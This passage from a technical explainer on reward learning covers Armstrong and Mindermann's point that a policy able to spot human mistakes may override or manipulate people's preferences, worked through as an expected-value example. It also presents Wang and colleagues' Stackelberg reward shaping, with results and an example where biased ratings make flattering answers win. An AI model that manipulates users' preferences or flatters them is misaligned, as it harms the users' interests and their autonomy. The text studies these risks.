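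All of these methods rely on a normative assumption, such as that an informed judgement is closer to the true reward than a quick one. This is less of an obstacle for a developer than for an outside observer, because the true reward here is the principal's considered standard, and the developer can state part of it directly.

A policy that can recognise people's mistakes also has a reason to take decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument by Milli and colleagues. The policy might even change what people want. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 1 by their real preferences. Manipulating them into wanting something easy to supply is worth 0.9 by those preferences, but 20 if the new preferences count. If the policy gives the new preferences a 1% chance of counting, manipulation has an expected value of $0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 0.9 =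 1.09$, which is more than 1, so the policy chooses it.

### Choosing a reward that anticipates the policy

The principal can make corrections as well. The Stackelberg model by Wang and colleagues, introduced earlier with the politics example, lets the developer choose a reward that differs from the user's valuation $v$ because the KL penalty will weaken its effect. For each prompt, the developer solves

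$$\max_{0 \le r \le B}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[v(y)],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy's best response to $r$ under the KL penalty. The cap $B$ limits how far the policy can move, since the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most of order $B/\beta$.

The closed form for $\pi_r$ explains why the best reward has the two levels described earlier. Differentiating the user's expected value with respect to the reward for one response gives

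$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[v]}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y)\,\big(v(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[v]\big).$$

Raising the reward of any response that is better than the policy's current average helps the user, so the developer should raise it all the way to $B$, and lower the reward of any response below the average to 0. The threshold $m$ is the only solution of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[w(y)\,(v(y)-m)\big] = 0,$$

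where $w(y)$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses with $v(y) \ge m$ and 1 for the rest. The left side falls as $m$ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. In the politics example, with $B = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the equation is $0.9(1-m) + 0.1e^3(2-m) = 0$, which gives the threshold of 1.69.

A hard threshold can turn a tiny difference in valuation into the full reward, so in practice Wang and colleagues use the smoother $B\,\sigma(\alpha(v(y)-m))$, where $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. They tested this by steering two 8-billion-parameter language models during generation, without retraining them. They used two steering methods: ARGS, which scores candidate next tokens with the reward model, and controlled decoding, which uses a network trained to predict the final reward. They used public reward models both to compute $v$ and to measure the results.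 Separately, they had GPT-4 compare responses with and without shaping on 300 prompts.

| Prompts and model | Steering method | Reward before steering | Unshaped | Shaped | Shaped wins or ties, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | Controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| SHP, Qwen | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
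| SHP, Qwen | Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| SHP, Llama | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

Shaping raised the reward in every row. The GPT-4 results are harder to interpret, because counting ties as successes would put a method above 50% even against an equally good one. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama because it did not improve on the original model even without shaping.

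The cap seems to matter too. When unshaped, uncapped ARGS followed the reward more strongly, its score rose but its win-or-tie rate against the unsteered model fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this.

The method takes the user's valuation as known, so it corrects for a bias in the starting policy but not for one in the ratings from which the developer learned $v$. Adding random noise to the guiding reward hardly changed the results (3.31 instead of 3.33 in one setting, and 3.40 either way in another), but random noise, unlike a biased rater, does not favour any kind of answer. Shaping also helped in three tests where a different reward model scored the responses, although in one the gain was only from −4.58 to −4.52. However, another reward model trained on human preferences may share the same bias. Wang and colleagues say that safe use requires carefully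 curated preference data.

If the valuation is wrong, shaping can amplify the error. Suppose the starting policy gives the two business-plan answers equal probability, and the developer takes the raters' scores, 1 for the accurate answer and 1.5 for the flattering one, as the user's valuation. With a cap of 3, the shaped reward is 3 for the flattering answer and 0 for the accurate one. At $\beta = 1$, shaping raises the share of flattering answers to 95%, from 62% under ordinary RLHF.

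A developer who is unsure about the raters can use the expected valuation instead, because the objective is an average. If the chance that praise sways the raters is 10%, the flattering answer has an expected value of 1.35 and still gets the full reward. After the three expert judgements, its expected value drops to 0.83, below the accurate answer's 1. The accurate answer then gets the full reward, and the policy gives that answer 95% of the time.
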